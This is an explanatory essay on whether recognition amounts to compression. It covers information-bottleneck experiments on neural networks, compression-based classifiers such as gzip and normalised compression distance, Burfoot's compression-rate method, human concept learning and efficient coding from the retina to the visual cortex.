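They explained the difference with a model that has a single hidden unit. Suppose the input is a random number from a standard bell curve. The unit multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh, and the experimenter sorts the result into one of 30 bins. The measured information is then the entropy of the bin number, which one can calculate for different weights:

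| Weight | Measured information, in bits | Where the outputs fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | In a few bins around zero |
| 1 | 4.9 | Almost evenly across all 30 bins |
| 10 | 2.0 | 87% in the two end bins |
| 100 | 1.2 | 99% in the two end bins |

Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU flattens out on only one side, so half the inputs give zero, but the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, and the information keeps rising.

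The tanh unit always gives different inputs different outputs, even at a weight of 100. The bins used for the measurement merge these outputs, but the network doesn't use the bins.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the role of randomness by using the whole training set at every step, which removes chance from the updates. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The researchers also found a gap in the theory. Wandering weights increase the uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with. That doesn't imply more uncertainty about the input when the weights are fixed and the layer's output is known, which is the uncertainty that compression concerns.

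Compression also failed to predict performance on new examples. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs overfitted even though they compressed, while ReLU networks did well on new inputs without compressing. Larger ReLU networks trained on MNIST again showed no compression. Saxe and colleagues contradict themselves about the larger tanh networks, reporting compression in the text but, in a figure caption, none outside the final layer.

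One of their experiments supports a weaker version of the original claim. They trained a network without activation functions on a task with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's total information about the input rose during training. Its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning to use the other 30. A digit classifier could similarly lose information about slant while it gains information about shape, and measuring only the total would not reveal this.

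### Why the number of bits hardly moves

Mutual information is almost useless for this question unless the layer's values are binned or have noise added. Identifying an image picked at random from the 60,000 MNIST training images takes log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits. If a layer produces a different set of values for each image, the exact values identify the image, so the mutual information I(X;T) between the image X and the values T is 15.9 bits. Training can change the values, but I(X;T) stays at 15.9 bits unless two images end up with exactly the same ones.

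Two different images practically never produce exactly the same activations in a tanh layer. ReLU and pooling can produce exact matches, but two different images rarely match on every unit of a wide layer. If the inputs can vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and a tanh layer is infinite.

The 15.9 bits are enough to pick an image from a known list. Storing an unfamiliar digit takes far more, about 972 bits. Picking takes fewer bits because the list already contains the pictures.

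In a network close to neural collapse, the codes for all sevens are nearly the same. If all images of the same digit had exactly the same code, the layer would contain 3.32 bits. If their codes differ only in the ninth decimal place, it still contains 15.9 bits, because mutual information counts a tiny difference between codes as fully as a large one, though later layers may be unable to use the tiny one.

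Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, got around this by adding noise, a small random number, to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use, so that very small differences were lost. On 10,000 MNIST images, a network without noise made about 50 errors. With a noise level of 0.1 it made 51, and with 0.5 it made 2,200. A network with mild noise therefore recognises digits just as well, and its mutual information is finite and can change.

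Goldfeld and colleagues added mild noise to the tanh network from the 2017 experiment and still found the compression phase. They traced this to the codes of inputs with the same label, which moved together until the noise made them indistinguishable. In such a network, I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable.

Their smallest example is a single tanh unit with four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 share one label, and 3 has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs are the same and carry no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and the information approaches 2 bits, enough to identify any of the four inputs. Then the three inputs with the same label move one after another into the flat end of the tanh curve, where their outputs merge. This leaves two clusters, one three times as common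 as the other, and the information falls to about 0.81 bits.

Binning has much the same effect as noise, so the earlier experiments had measured clustering too. This explains the original result well, because it accounts for both the drop and its absence in most ReLU networks. But the drop then need not mean that the network lost information, because in a network without noise, the codes of two sevens can move very close together and still remain distinct.

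A network trained on MNIST grouped images by digit while keeping nearly all of them distinct. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each hidden unit's output was above or below zero. Throughout training, these signs still carried close to log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information about the image, the maximum for 10,000 images. Even in the narrowest hidden layer, which had 128 units, almost every image had its own pattern of signs. Yet after one epoch, images of the same digit were already noticeably closer together in that layer than images of different digits.

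Clustering didn't reliably help either. On the original task, Goldfeld and colleagues trained a second network with a constraint on its weights that prevented tight clusters. This network didn't compress, and it got 98% of test inputs right, compared with 97% for the network that did. In the compressing network, the loss on test inputs began to rise around epoch 3,200 while the compression continued.

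### When every image has one right label

The theory would have another problem even if everyone agreed on a measurement. According to the theory, early layers keep a lot of information about the image, and later layers lose a little information about the label in exchange for discarding more of the image. This trade was possible in the 2017 task because Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had deliberately made the labels slightly random.

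Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that the trade-off disappears when every image has exactly one right label and the network labels them all correctly. Processing can't create information about the digit, so if the answer contains all 3.32 bits, every earlier layer must contain them too. Later layers can still discard more of the image, but they lose no information about the digit by doing so.

A few errors leave little room for a trade. Fano's inequality gives the largest uncertainty about the label that is compatible with a given error rate. If a network mislabels 1% of equally common digits, the limit is

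h(0.01) + 0.01 × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 bits

where h(0.01) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 1%. Every layer must then contain between 3.21 and 3.32 bits about the digit.

Cross-entropy also doesn't penalise a network for keeping more of the image. Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST with a network that had to pass everything through a hidden layer of two noisy units. Trained with cross-entropy alone, the layer kept about 11.5 bits about the image. Adding a penalty on this information, I(X;T), however small, reduced it to about 3.3 bits, with one compact cluster per digit and almost no loss of information about the label. Cross-entropy alone therefore didn't produce the compact code, even though the network could have used it with practically no loss of accuracy. This is some of the clearest evidence that learning to label images isn't enough to make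 a network discard the rest of the information in them.

The objection does not apply to every task. In an article in R&D World, Kolchinsky says that the trade-off between compression and prediction still holds for less certain tasks, such as predicting the weather from noisy data. It would also hold for a badly smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9. But in most collections of labelled images, including MNIST, each image has a single label that is assumed to be correct.

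### Networks that run backwards

If good recognition required the hidden layers to lose information, a network that can't lose any should do badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one to find out. Each block of their network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

(b, a + F(b))

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. Say a is 5, b is 2, and F turns 2 into 7. The block outputs 2 and 12. To go backwards, one reads off b = 2, calculates F(2) = 7 again, and subtracts it from 12 to get a = 5. F itself can be irreversible, since nobody ever has to undo it.

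Pooling would lose information, so the network doesn't use it. It shrinks the grid by moving the four values of each 2 by 2 block into four separate channels, which keeps every value.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained a reversible network with 29 million weights to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network with 26 million weights. A wider version of the reversible network matched ResNet-50's error rate but had 181 million weights. When the researchers ran the smaller reversible network backwards from its last reversible layer, they recovered the photographs with an average error of about three parts in a million.

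A photograph enters this network as 150,528 numbers, and the last reversible layer still has 150,528. The network loses information only after that layer, when it averages the numbers over the remaining 7 by 7 grid, which leaves 3,072 values, sets the negative ones to zero and computes 1,000 scores.

This refutes the claim that a good recogniser has to discard the image layer by layer. It doesn't refute the claim that recognition ends in a small code, since the network still compresses the image in its final steps. Those steps are an average and a set of weighted sums, which would do very badly on raw pixels. They work because a hundred reversible blocks have already rearranged the photograph into a form in which the class is easy to read off. Rearranging the image is therefore a larger part of recognition in this network than compressing it.

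The reversible layers have something in common with compression. Jacobsen and colleagues applied two simple classifiers to the output at each depth, a nearest-neighbour method and one that draws flat boundaries between classes. Both became more accurate with depth, much as they did on an ordinary ResNet. In the final layer, about 200 directions were enough for almost full accuracy on a hundred classes. The network had become insensitive to most small changes in the image. Around a typical photograph, 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 possible directions of change accounted for 97% of its response, measured as squared size. The other changes barely alter the code. Exact arithmetic can recover them, but modest noise would probably hide many of them.

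The experiment shows what is possible, but not what usually happens. Most image classifiers have pooling or similar steps that can lose information, and researchers have to measure how much these steps lose.

### Measurements from 2026

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the need for bins or added noise by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has 1,024 possible patterns. The entropy of these patterns equals I(X;T), and one can calculate it by running the test images through the network and counting how often each pattern occurs.

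The counting works only if there are many more images than patterns. They estimate that 10,000 images are enough for about ten units. With too many units, almost every image gets its own pattern, and the measured value stays at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the true value. They argue that this error makes several earlier measurements on binary and other low-precision networks unreliable.

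They trained 375 networks on the 2017 task, MNIST and two other image collections. Compression was common. In a large majority of cases, the information in a layer ended at least 25% below its peak. One MNIST network, which classified 96.8% of test images correctly, finished with slightly more than 3.32 bits in its last hidden layer, and 3.32 bits is the amount needed to pick out one of ten equally likely labels. The network had reduced the digits to little more than ten patterns, one for each label, though it was not explicitly trained to do so.

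The layer did lose information, but some loss was unavoidable because ten binary units can hold at most 10 bits, too few for the whole image. The result shows that a narrow layer may shrink its code well below its capacity, but it doesn't show what wide layers do. The timing also differed from the 2017 account. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the information was highest in the first epoch, with no initial rise.

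They then asked whether networks that kept less information about the image were more accurate. The answer depended on the network. In this selection of their results, a negative correlation means that compression went with higher accuracy, and a positive one means the opposite:

| Images | Network | Correlation between information kept and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wide first layer, then four narrow ones | −0.76 |
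| MNIST | Hourglass, with a very narrow middle | +0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Bottleneck, with a very narrow layer near the end | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 with other layer widths | +0.49 |

Nothnagel and Geiger report 19 correlations, of which 12 were positive and statistically significant and only 4 were negative and significant. Some of the positive ones are easy to explain. The narrowest hourglass and bottleneck networks had a layer of two binary units, which can distinguish only four of ten categories, so they compressed their input too much and lost information about the label. Nothnagel and Geiger give the same general explanation, that a code can be small because it has dropped either irrelevant details or relevant ones. They add that this doesn't explain every result. In some networks, for example, they were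 surprised to find that stronger weight decay led to more information about the image.

Goldfeld and colleagues had found that clustering and information go together. Adilova and colleagues examined this connection by comparing about 500 finished models, including transformers and networks that classify news articles. Some of the networks learned how much noise to add to their codes. Others multiplied their codes by random factors (Gaussian dropout), which Adilova and colleagues proved also keeps the mutual information finite.

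Models with tighter clusters tended to keep more information about the input. The rank correlation between tightness and information was 0.83 on test images for the networks that learned their own noise, and 0.46 on training images for those with dropout. Among the networks that learned their own noise, the more accurate ones also kept more information.

This finding is compatible with the earlier one, although it looks like the reverse. Tightness depends on the spread within a class relative to the distance between classes, while information depends on the spread relative to the noise. Two sevens whose codes are 0.01 apart are easy to tell apart if the noise is 0.001 and practically impossible if it is 1. Goldfeld and colleagues kept the noise fixed, so tighter clusters meant less information. When networks learn their noise level, a more accurate one can have tight clusters and very little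 noise, and so keep more of the input. In these networks, noise also both scatters the codes and hides the input, which probably explains part of the correlation.

The relationship wasn't stable. It reversed in two configurations of one dropout network, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.37. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises affects both quantities, but leave this for later work. Their results are a good reason not to treat neural collapse as proof that a network has forgotten its inputs.

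Neither study shows how much of its input a large photograph classifier loses from layer to layer. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) examined nine such networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they trained a simple decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from the layer's output. They scored the decoder by the share of the patches' variation it reproduced, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

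In seven of the nine networks, the score started near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose again at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79.

These figures probably overstate the loss. In the narrower layers, more powerful decoders recovered more, so the scores are lower limits on how much the layers keep. Patches also overlap, so information lost at one position may be kept at a neighbouring one. A layer with 3 by 3 filters and 128 channels in and out reduces the 1,152 numbers in each patch to 128, but unless it skips positions, the whole grid has as many numbers after the layer as before.

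Most of the loss seems to come from the network's architecture. A layer's score depended strongly on how much its input varied relative to the number of channels available to describe it. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, the score changed surprisingly little. Averaged over layers, 10 of 13 networks kept slightly less of the input with trained weights than with random ones (they had trained four more networks on smaller photographs). The largest average difference was 0.10, in AlexNet. Training may well affect which details survive, but on this measure it has little effect on how much a layer passes on.

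A high score deep in a network doesn't mean the original photograph is still there. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 when the network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it was trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Random weights in the tested layers gave nearly the same average gap between the two networks, so the difference came from what the earlier layers passed on. With only ten classes to separate, the earlier layers had probably reduced the photographs to something much simpler, which the last layer could pass on almost intact.

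## File compressors used as recognisers

Unlike a neural network, which has to learn its codes from examples, a file compressor such as gzip has a built-in method of shortening files. Nobody designed it to recognise anything, but since the early 2000s researchers have used compressors to identify languages, authors, objects and handwritten digits. If recognition is compression in any direct sense, these programs should be good at recognition.

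### Normalised compression distance

Gzip finds sequences of bytes that have occurred before and replaces each repeat with a short reference to the earlier copy. Two files with a lot in common therefore take up less space compressed together than apart. In *Clustering by Compression* (2005), Cilibrasi and Vitányi used this to measure how different two files are. Let C(x) be the compressed size of file x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x and y joined end to end. The normalised compression distance, or NCD, is

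NCD(x,y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The numerator is the number of extra bytes the compressor needs to encode the larger file once it has the smaller one. Dividing by the denominator expresses this as a share of the larger file.

Suppose gzip reduces one 7 to 120 bytes, another 7 to 130, and the two joined together to 190. Their distance is (190 − 120) / 130 = 0.54, so roughly half of the second 7 is new. Suppose a 3 takes 140 bytes alone and 250 when joined to the first 7. Their distance is (250 − 120) / 140 = 0.93. A nearest-neighbour program that had stored the second 7 and the 3 would label the first image "7".

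The division matters because the significance of a difference depends on the length of the files. Cilibrasi and Vitányi point out that two genomes that differ in 9,000 places are very different if they are mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 bases, but nearly identical if they are nuclear genomes of 3 billion bases. The NCD is close to 0 for identical files and about 1 for unrelated files, or slightly more because real compressors are imperfect. In a comparison of mitochondrial DNA from 24 species, the NCD was 0.27 between the brown bear and polar bear, 0.67 between the human and chimpanzee, and 0.95 between the chimpanzee and carp. Most pairs fell between 0.9 and 1.

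In the ideal version of this distance, C(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that produces x. The ideal distance between two files is small if they are similar in any way a program could detect. But no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and *Bridging Machine Learning and Algorithmic Information Theory, Part VII* warns that its theory does not guarantee that gzip gives a close approximation.

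Gzip reads a file as a single line of bytes, so images must first be converted to that form, usually by writing out the pixels row by row. Two sevens then both start with a stretch of blank paper, followed by a few long runs of ink for the bar and many short runs for the stem, so gzip can build much of the second from pieces of the first. Moving a 7 two pixels to the right hardly matters, because it adds two blank pixels at the start of the file and removes two at the end, and gzip finds the same sequences two places later. A change in slant matters more, because it changes the gap between the ink in one row and the ink in the next, which breaks long repeats into short ones. In a greyscale image, even a difference of one grey level interrupts a repeat. Gzip therefore has some unintended invariance to position, but much less to style.

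### Digits, objects and textures

Cilibrasi and Vitányi first tried 30 black-and-white images of handwritten fours, fives and sixes. They calculated the NCD for every pair and used a program to arrange the images in a tree, which placed 28 of the 30 on the right branches. Clustering worked less well with all ten digits, so they described each image by 80 compression distances and trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on them. It recognised 87% of digits, when the best systems of the time scored in the upper 90s, and part of that accuracy came from the trained classifier.

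Cohen and Vitányi (2012), in *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications*, extended the distance from pairs to groups. Their method assigns a new item to the group whose combined distance grows least when the item joins, which is closer to measuring how well the item fits a category than how much it resembles one example. On simulated cells of two types, this raised accuracy from 57% to 91%. On the first 1,000 MNIST digits, pairwise distances gave 82% accuracy and group distances 85%, while a trained classifier using both reached 99.6%. Such a large improvement from combining two mediocre measures is surprising, and repeating it on the 10,000 standard test images would make it more convincing.

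In the digit experiment, their program kept finding subgroups within a single digit class that were further apart than the closest pair of different digits. By the compressor's measure, the ten digits were not the most natural way to divide the images, so people had to supply the categories.

In an informal experiment in 2023, a programmer used gzip to compare MNIST digits with about 100 stored examples and classified about 78% correctly. The published code mistakenly adds each pair of images together pixel by pixel instead of joining the files, so gzip compressed an overlay of the two digits.

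Comparing pixels directly works better, at least when there are enough examples. Whitelam (2021), in *Improving the Accuracy of Nearest-Neighbor Classification Using Principled Construction and Stochastic Sampling*, treated each image as a vector of 784 pixel values and looked for the stored image whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. With 1,000 stored digits, this was right about 90% of the time, compared with 82% for pairwise NCD. With all 60,000, pixel comparison reached 97.2%.

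Compression did much better on photographs of objects. Heidemann and Ritter used a measure closely related to the NCD, C(x) + C(y) − C(xy), which estimates the mutual information between two images. Their main test had 100 objects, each photographed from 72 angles against a dark background. With stored views 10 degrees apart, gzip identified 99.4% of the remaining views, and with only three stored views per object it identified 82%. They also tried to match 50 pairs of texture photographs and to find photographs from the same category, using 20 categories such as buses and mushrooms. The table gives the error rates alongside those of two simple methods, one that compares images pixel by pixel and one that compares only how many pixels are dark, medium or light.

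| Task | gzip | bzip2 | Pixel by pixel | Grey-level counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 objects, stored views 20 degrees apart | 1.7% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 10.1% |
| 50 textures | 22.0% | 25.0% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| 20 categories of photographs | 26.2% | 20.4% | 72.5% | 43.6% |

Heidemann and Ritter concluded that compression is very likely a key component of any universal theory of pattern recognition. Their results show that shared sequences of pixels carry a surprising amount of information about what a photograph contains. But the methods they compared it with were deliberately basic, and they acknowledge that specialised systems did better on objects and textures.

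### The gzip text classifier

Gzip suits text better than images because the same words recur letter for letter. In *Less is More*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022) combined gzip with a nearest-neighbour method and reported that it beat BERT, a pretrained language model, on all five datasets that differed from BERT's training data, including four in languages with little training data.

The result attracted a lot of attention, and a correction followed. The program classified each text by the labels of the two texts nearest to it. If one was about sport and the other about politics, the vote was tied, and the scoring code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Sinai (2023) credits Ken Schutte with raising the problem. The developers replied that they had reported an upper limit and had scored the other nearest-neighbour methods in the same way. That is a fair defence of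 those comparisons, but BERT could give only one label for each text.

*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023) gives scores with ties broken at random:

| News articles in | gzip, original scoring | gzip, random tie-breaking | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.5% | 56.3% | 86.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi | 90.5% | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Swahili | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.7% |

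Gzip's lead over BERT in the three African languages disappears, though the gap in Kinyarwanda is only one point. A comparison with a "bag of words", a list of the words in a text that discards their order, weakens the compression argument more. When used to measure the distance between texts, the bag of words ran faster and matched or beat gzip, which preserves the full text.

### Recognising by keeping every example

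All these nearest-neighbour programs use compression only to measure similarity. They join two files, compress them together and keep only the length of the result. They store their examples whole and never form a code that represents sevens in general.

Whitelam's pixel-comparing program also uses no compressor. Its 60,000 stored digits take up about 376 million bits, compared with 640,000 for the small network described earlier, which has about 20,000 weights of 32 bits each. Yet the program gets 97.2% of new digits right, so a recogniser can do well without any compact abstraction.

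Much of that store is redundant. Whitelam wrote an algorithm that merges similar images of the same digit into averages, and starts a new average whenever an image is closest to an average for the wrong digit. This cut the store to about 15% of its size without losing accuracy. A set of 1,000 images shrank to 144 averages with the error rate still at 10%, but the error rate rose to 14% with 36 averages and to about 50% with ten, one per digit. By contrast, one average per digit is nearly enough in a network close to neural collapse.

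Whitelam got his best results by storing more averages. He drew many overlapping batches of 5,000 digits, reduced each batch to about 750 averages, and used all the averages together. With 200 batches, the error rate fell to 1.6%, but the program held around 150,000 averages, more than twice the number of images it started with.

### Burfoot's compression rate method

Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, imagines an engineer who predicts how much weight a bridge can bear by looking up the most similar bridge in a huge almanac. He considers this method, nearest-neighbour prediction, a poor substitute for a theory, because someone has to build and break every bridge in the almanac, and few of them may resemble the one in question.

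Burfoot's alternative is to judge theories, including theories of what images look like, by how well they compress data. He had described the method in 2010 in *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, on the rationality discussion site LessWrong. A researcher collects a large database, writes a theory of it as a lossless compression program, and adds the length of the program to the length of the compressed data. The theory with the lowest total wins. Counting the program's length stops anyone from winning by hiding the data in the program.

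This is an empirical contest, because no compressor can shorten every file. There are fewer short files than long ones, so a compressor works only if its assumptions about the data are right. The PNG format, for example, saves space on photographs because it assumes that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and they usually are. Burfoot wanted to use much richer assumptions. Compressing months of video from a camera beside a highway would eventually require a theory of cars, with their hubcaps, windscreens and number plates. Such a theory would take more bits to store than it saved on a single picture, but on a huge database it could save more than it took.

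The crucial assumption, which he called the Reusability Hypothesis, is that abstractions useful for practical purposes are also useful for compression. His simplest example is a dictionary. Spelling out a seven-letter word takes 7 × log₂ 26, or about 33 bits. A compressor with a list of 20,000 seven-letter words can instead give the word's position in the list, which takes about 14 bits. Likewise, a program that can recognise faces should have an advantage in compressing portraits.

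Some readers thought he was repackaging minimum message length, the established principle of choosing the theory with the shortest total description. Others wanted one real case where the method had beaten ordinary research. One predicted that funding AI research on this basis would produce a lot of work on general data compression and very little AI for at least a few years.

### Does lossless compression reward noise?

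One commenter argued that a theory of cars would not help compress the highway video, because the exact pixel values contain too many exceptions. A thousand photographs of the same person all differ. On this view, identifying the face is object recognition and has little to do with compressing the file.

The best reply was that a compressor can store a three-dimensional model of the car and a list of pixel-by-pixel corrections. If the model is reasonably accurate, the corrections take fewer bits than the original pixels. Adding corrections in this way makes any lossy method lossless. The commenter who made this point still thought that anyone who wanted machine vision would do better to work on it directly.

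The reply shows that abstractions can help, but they may account for only a tiny part of the score. Storing an MNIST digit exactly takes roughly 972 bits, and the identity of the digit can account for at most 3.32 of them. A theory of pen thickness and smudges that reduced the rest by 1% would save almost 10 bits, about three times as much. This calculation slightly understates the value of categories, because a crude compressor that has no representation of a seven may waste many more bits on shapes that nobody writes. Even so, the program that best models the ink could easily win a contest judged on total length.

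Completely unpredictable noise adds the same number of bits to every theory's total, so it doesn't change the ranking. The difficulty comes from predictable but irrelevant detail, such as the characteristic pattern of a camera's sensor.

Several commenters therefore preferred lossy compression, which can discard whatever a given purpose doesn't require. JPEG shrinks a photograph by about 90% with little visible change, and they thought it perverse to give it no credit for that. But someone then has to decide which details matter, and a person testing a camera for faults needs the ones JPEG removes. Lossless compression avoids that decision because anyone can check whether the file is restored exactly. As a compromise, one commenter suggested counting against a lossy method only the data needed to restore a picture to something a person wouldn't remember differently.

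Xie and colleagues, who also want networks to learn by compressing images, ran into the same difficulty. A recovered image should score low if a zebra on grass has become a horse, even though most pixels are unchanged, but redrawing the grass should hardly affect the score. They proposed scoring the image partly by what an object detector finds in it. They say they don't know whether this is the right test, and suggest that choosing what counts as important may lead to the core difficulty of visual recognition. The lossless method was meant to avoid making that choice.

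The compression experiments on digits already relied on losing some information. Cohen and Vitányi converted MNIST's grey levels to black and white before compressing the images. Heidemann and Ritter kept the grey levels in their photographs for simplicity, but expected that tolerating small differences in grey would improve recognition.

### Do better compressors recognise better?

Heidemann and Ritter's results give only weak support to the idea that better compression means better recognition. Gzip has settings that trade speed for smaller files. Moving from the fastest setting to the default reduced errors on the object test from 2.83% to 1.70%, but the strongest setting gave 1.72%. Bzip2, which usually produces smaller files than gzip, made almost six times as many errors as gzip on objects but fewer on categories of photographs. The kind of regularity a compressor exploits seems to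 matter more than the size of the file it produces.

That helps explain why the method is still used on DNA, a string of symbols in which exact repeats are meaningful. In *Normalized compression distance for DNA classification*, Hearne, Refahi and colleagues (2026) classified human genes with 89% accuracy using a gzip-based distance, better than similar earlier methods.

The evidence is stronger for compressors that learn. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to predict each pixel of a small image from the pixels before it. Such a model can also be used for compression. As its predictions improved, its internal representations became more useful for recognition, even though it was trained without labels. A simple classifier fitted to those representations reached 96.3% on CIFAR-10. This is roughly what the Reusability Hypothesis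 predicts. But the researchers had first shrunk the images and reduced their colours to a palette of 512, which removed much of the fine detail that lossless compression would have to preserve.

Language models show a similar pattern. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared about thirty public models and found that those that compressed new text into fewer bits also had higher average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The relationship was nearly linear. Larger models trained on more data tend to do well at both, so the correlation doesn't prove that better compression causes higher scores. The tests also cover much more than recognition.

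### Short descriptions and human concepts

People also seem to find compressible categories easier to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, the psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000) showed volunteers artificial objects that varied in a few yes-or-no features. The volunteers had to learn which objects belonged to a category. Feldman measured each category's complexity by counting how many times its shortest logical description mentions a feature.

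Suppose the objects are large or small, black or white, and round or square, which makes eight kinds. Each of these categories contains four of them:

| Category | Mentions of a feature in the shortest description |
|---|---|
| Large | 1 |
| Large and black, or small and white | 4 |
| An odd number of the properties large, black and round | 10 |

The last one takes ten because the description has to go through the combinations using only "and", "or" and "not". Across dozens of categories, Feldman found that the longer a category's shortest description was, the worse people did. If people simply memorised the members, they would do equally well on these three categories, since each has four members.

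Description length didn't fully explain how easily people learned a category. Swapping a category's members with its non-members leaves the length unchanged, yet people learned more easily when the members were the smaller group. The length also depends on which terms are treated as basic. If "one or the other but not both" were a basic term, the third category would need only three mentions. Anyone claiming that people prefer short descriptions therefore also has to specify the basic terms people start with.

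In Feldman's experiment, the short description is the rule for the category, which doesn't specify how to store any particular object. Someone who has learned "large" may still remember that an object was black. The volunteers also had an easier task than someone reading handwriting, because the objects' features were few and obvious, while a reader first has to find the strokes and corners.

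## From the eye to the visual cortex

To read a handwritten 7, a person has to find its strokes and corners in the light that falls on the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye. The number of cells carrying the signal falls between the eye and the brain, but then rises enormously. If the brain found the strokes and corners by steadily compressing the signal, each stage should have fewer cells than the last, or at least transmit fewer bits.

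Each eye has roughly a hundred million photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light. Most are rods, which work in dim light, and about 6 million are cones, which work in daylight. Other retinal cells combine the photoreceptors' signals and pass them to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve, with about a million fibres in each eye. The signals then pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head.

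*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much these stages can transmit. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second. Ganglion cells send spikes, brief electrical pulses that carry about 2 bits each. Strong stimuli can make these cells fire an average of 50 spikes per second, so their million fibres can transmit at most about 100 megabits per second. The retina therefore compresses the signal at least tenfold.

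V1 reverses this, with far more neurons than the two optic nerves have fibres. Zheng and Meister describe it as 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, which makes a billion neurons, or 500 for every optic nerve fibre. Other counts are several times lower but still give more than a hundred neurons per fibre. Even a cortical neuron that fires only a few times per second transmits about 10 bits per second, so a billion of them could transmit 10 gigabits per second, fifty times what both nerves can deliver. By the data processing inequality, the extra neurons can't add information about what is in front of the eyes, so most of their capacity must be redundant or serve some other purpose.

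### Removing redundancy

The idea that the senses compress their input is almost as old as information theory. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954), the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that much of what reaches the eye is redundant, meaning it can be predicted from the rest. He described a game of guessing the colours of a hidden picture one small square at a time. Players guess wrong mainly at the edges of objects, especially where an edge changes direction. To show how much these places matter, Attneave marked 38 points of sharp curvature on the outline of a sleeping cat and joined them with straight lines, which produced a drawing that is still obviously a cat. On the digit 7, the equivalent points are the corner and the ends of the two strokes.

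Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the early stages of each sense recode their input to remove redundancy, so that they can transmit the input with fewer spikes. This is compression in the sense of describing the input more briefly, ideally while losing almost no information.

Ganglion cells do something like this by subtraction. Many respond to the difference between the light at one spot and the average light around it. For example, a row of eight patches might have brightnesses 50, 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10 and 10. Subtracting the average of its two neighbours from each inner patch gives 0, 0, 20, −20, 0 and 0. Only the two cells at the boundary between bright and dark respond, but these six differences and the brightness of the two end patches are enough to work out the whole row.

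Some redundancy is worth keeping because repeated signals protect against noise. In very dim light, photons arrive so rarely that small differences mean little, and ganglion cells largely stop subtracting and add up light instead. In 2012, Doi and colleagues compared real ganglion cells with a model that made the best possible use of similar resources, and estimated the cells' efficiency at about 80%.

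Simon Laughlin ran a neat test on blowflies in 1981. A type of cell just behind the fly's photoreceptors signals contrast, which is how much brighter or darker something is than the average. The cell's voltage has a limited range, and noise limits how many levels later cells can tell apart. Suppose there are four levels. If each covers an equal range of contrasts, and natural contrasts cluster around zero, the levels might occur 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The entropy of the response is then 1.47 bits. If the cell instead uses each level 25% of the time, the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four levels allow.

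With many levels, the same reasoning gives a curve:

response(c) = maximum response × P(contrast ≤ c)

If a cell transmits contrast efficiently, its response should change steeply where contrasts are common and hardly at all where they are rare. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes such as woodland with a light detector, then recorded how the fly's cells responded to sudden changes in brightness. The responses closely matched the predicted curve, which is impressive because the prediction came from the scenes alone. But the rule depends only on how often each contrast occurs, not on what it means to the fly. The match is therefore evidence for efficient transmission, but it doesn't show how a fly tells one thing from another.

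### More neurons, fewer of them active

If the brain's aim were to save neurons, V1 would make no sense. One explanation is that it saves activity instead.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe small patches of nature photographs as sums of basic patterns. The program chose the patterns φ and the amount a of each one to

minimise Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch I, summed over its pixels. The second penalises every nonzero amount, which favours using few patterns for each patch, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Although the formula doesn't specify edges, the patterns after training were short bars and edges at particular places and angles, much like those that make V1's "simple cells" fire. Olshausen and Field later used more patterns than pixels, in line with the expansion in the cortex.

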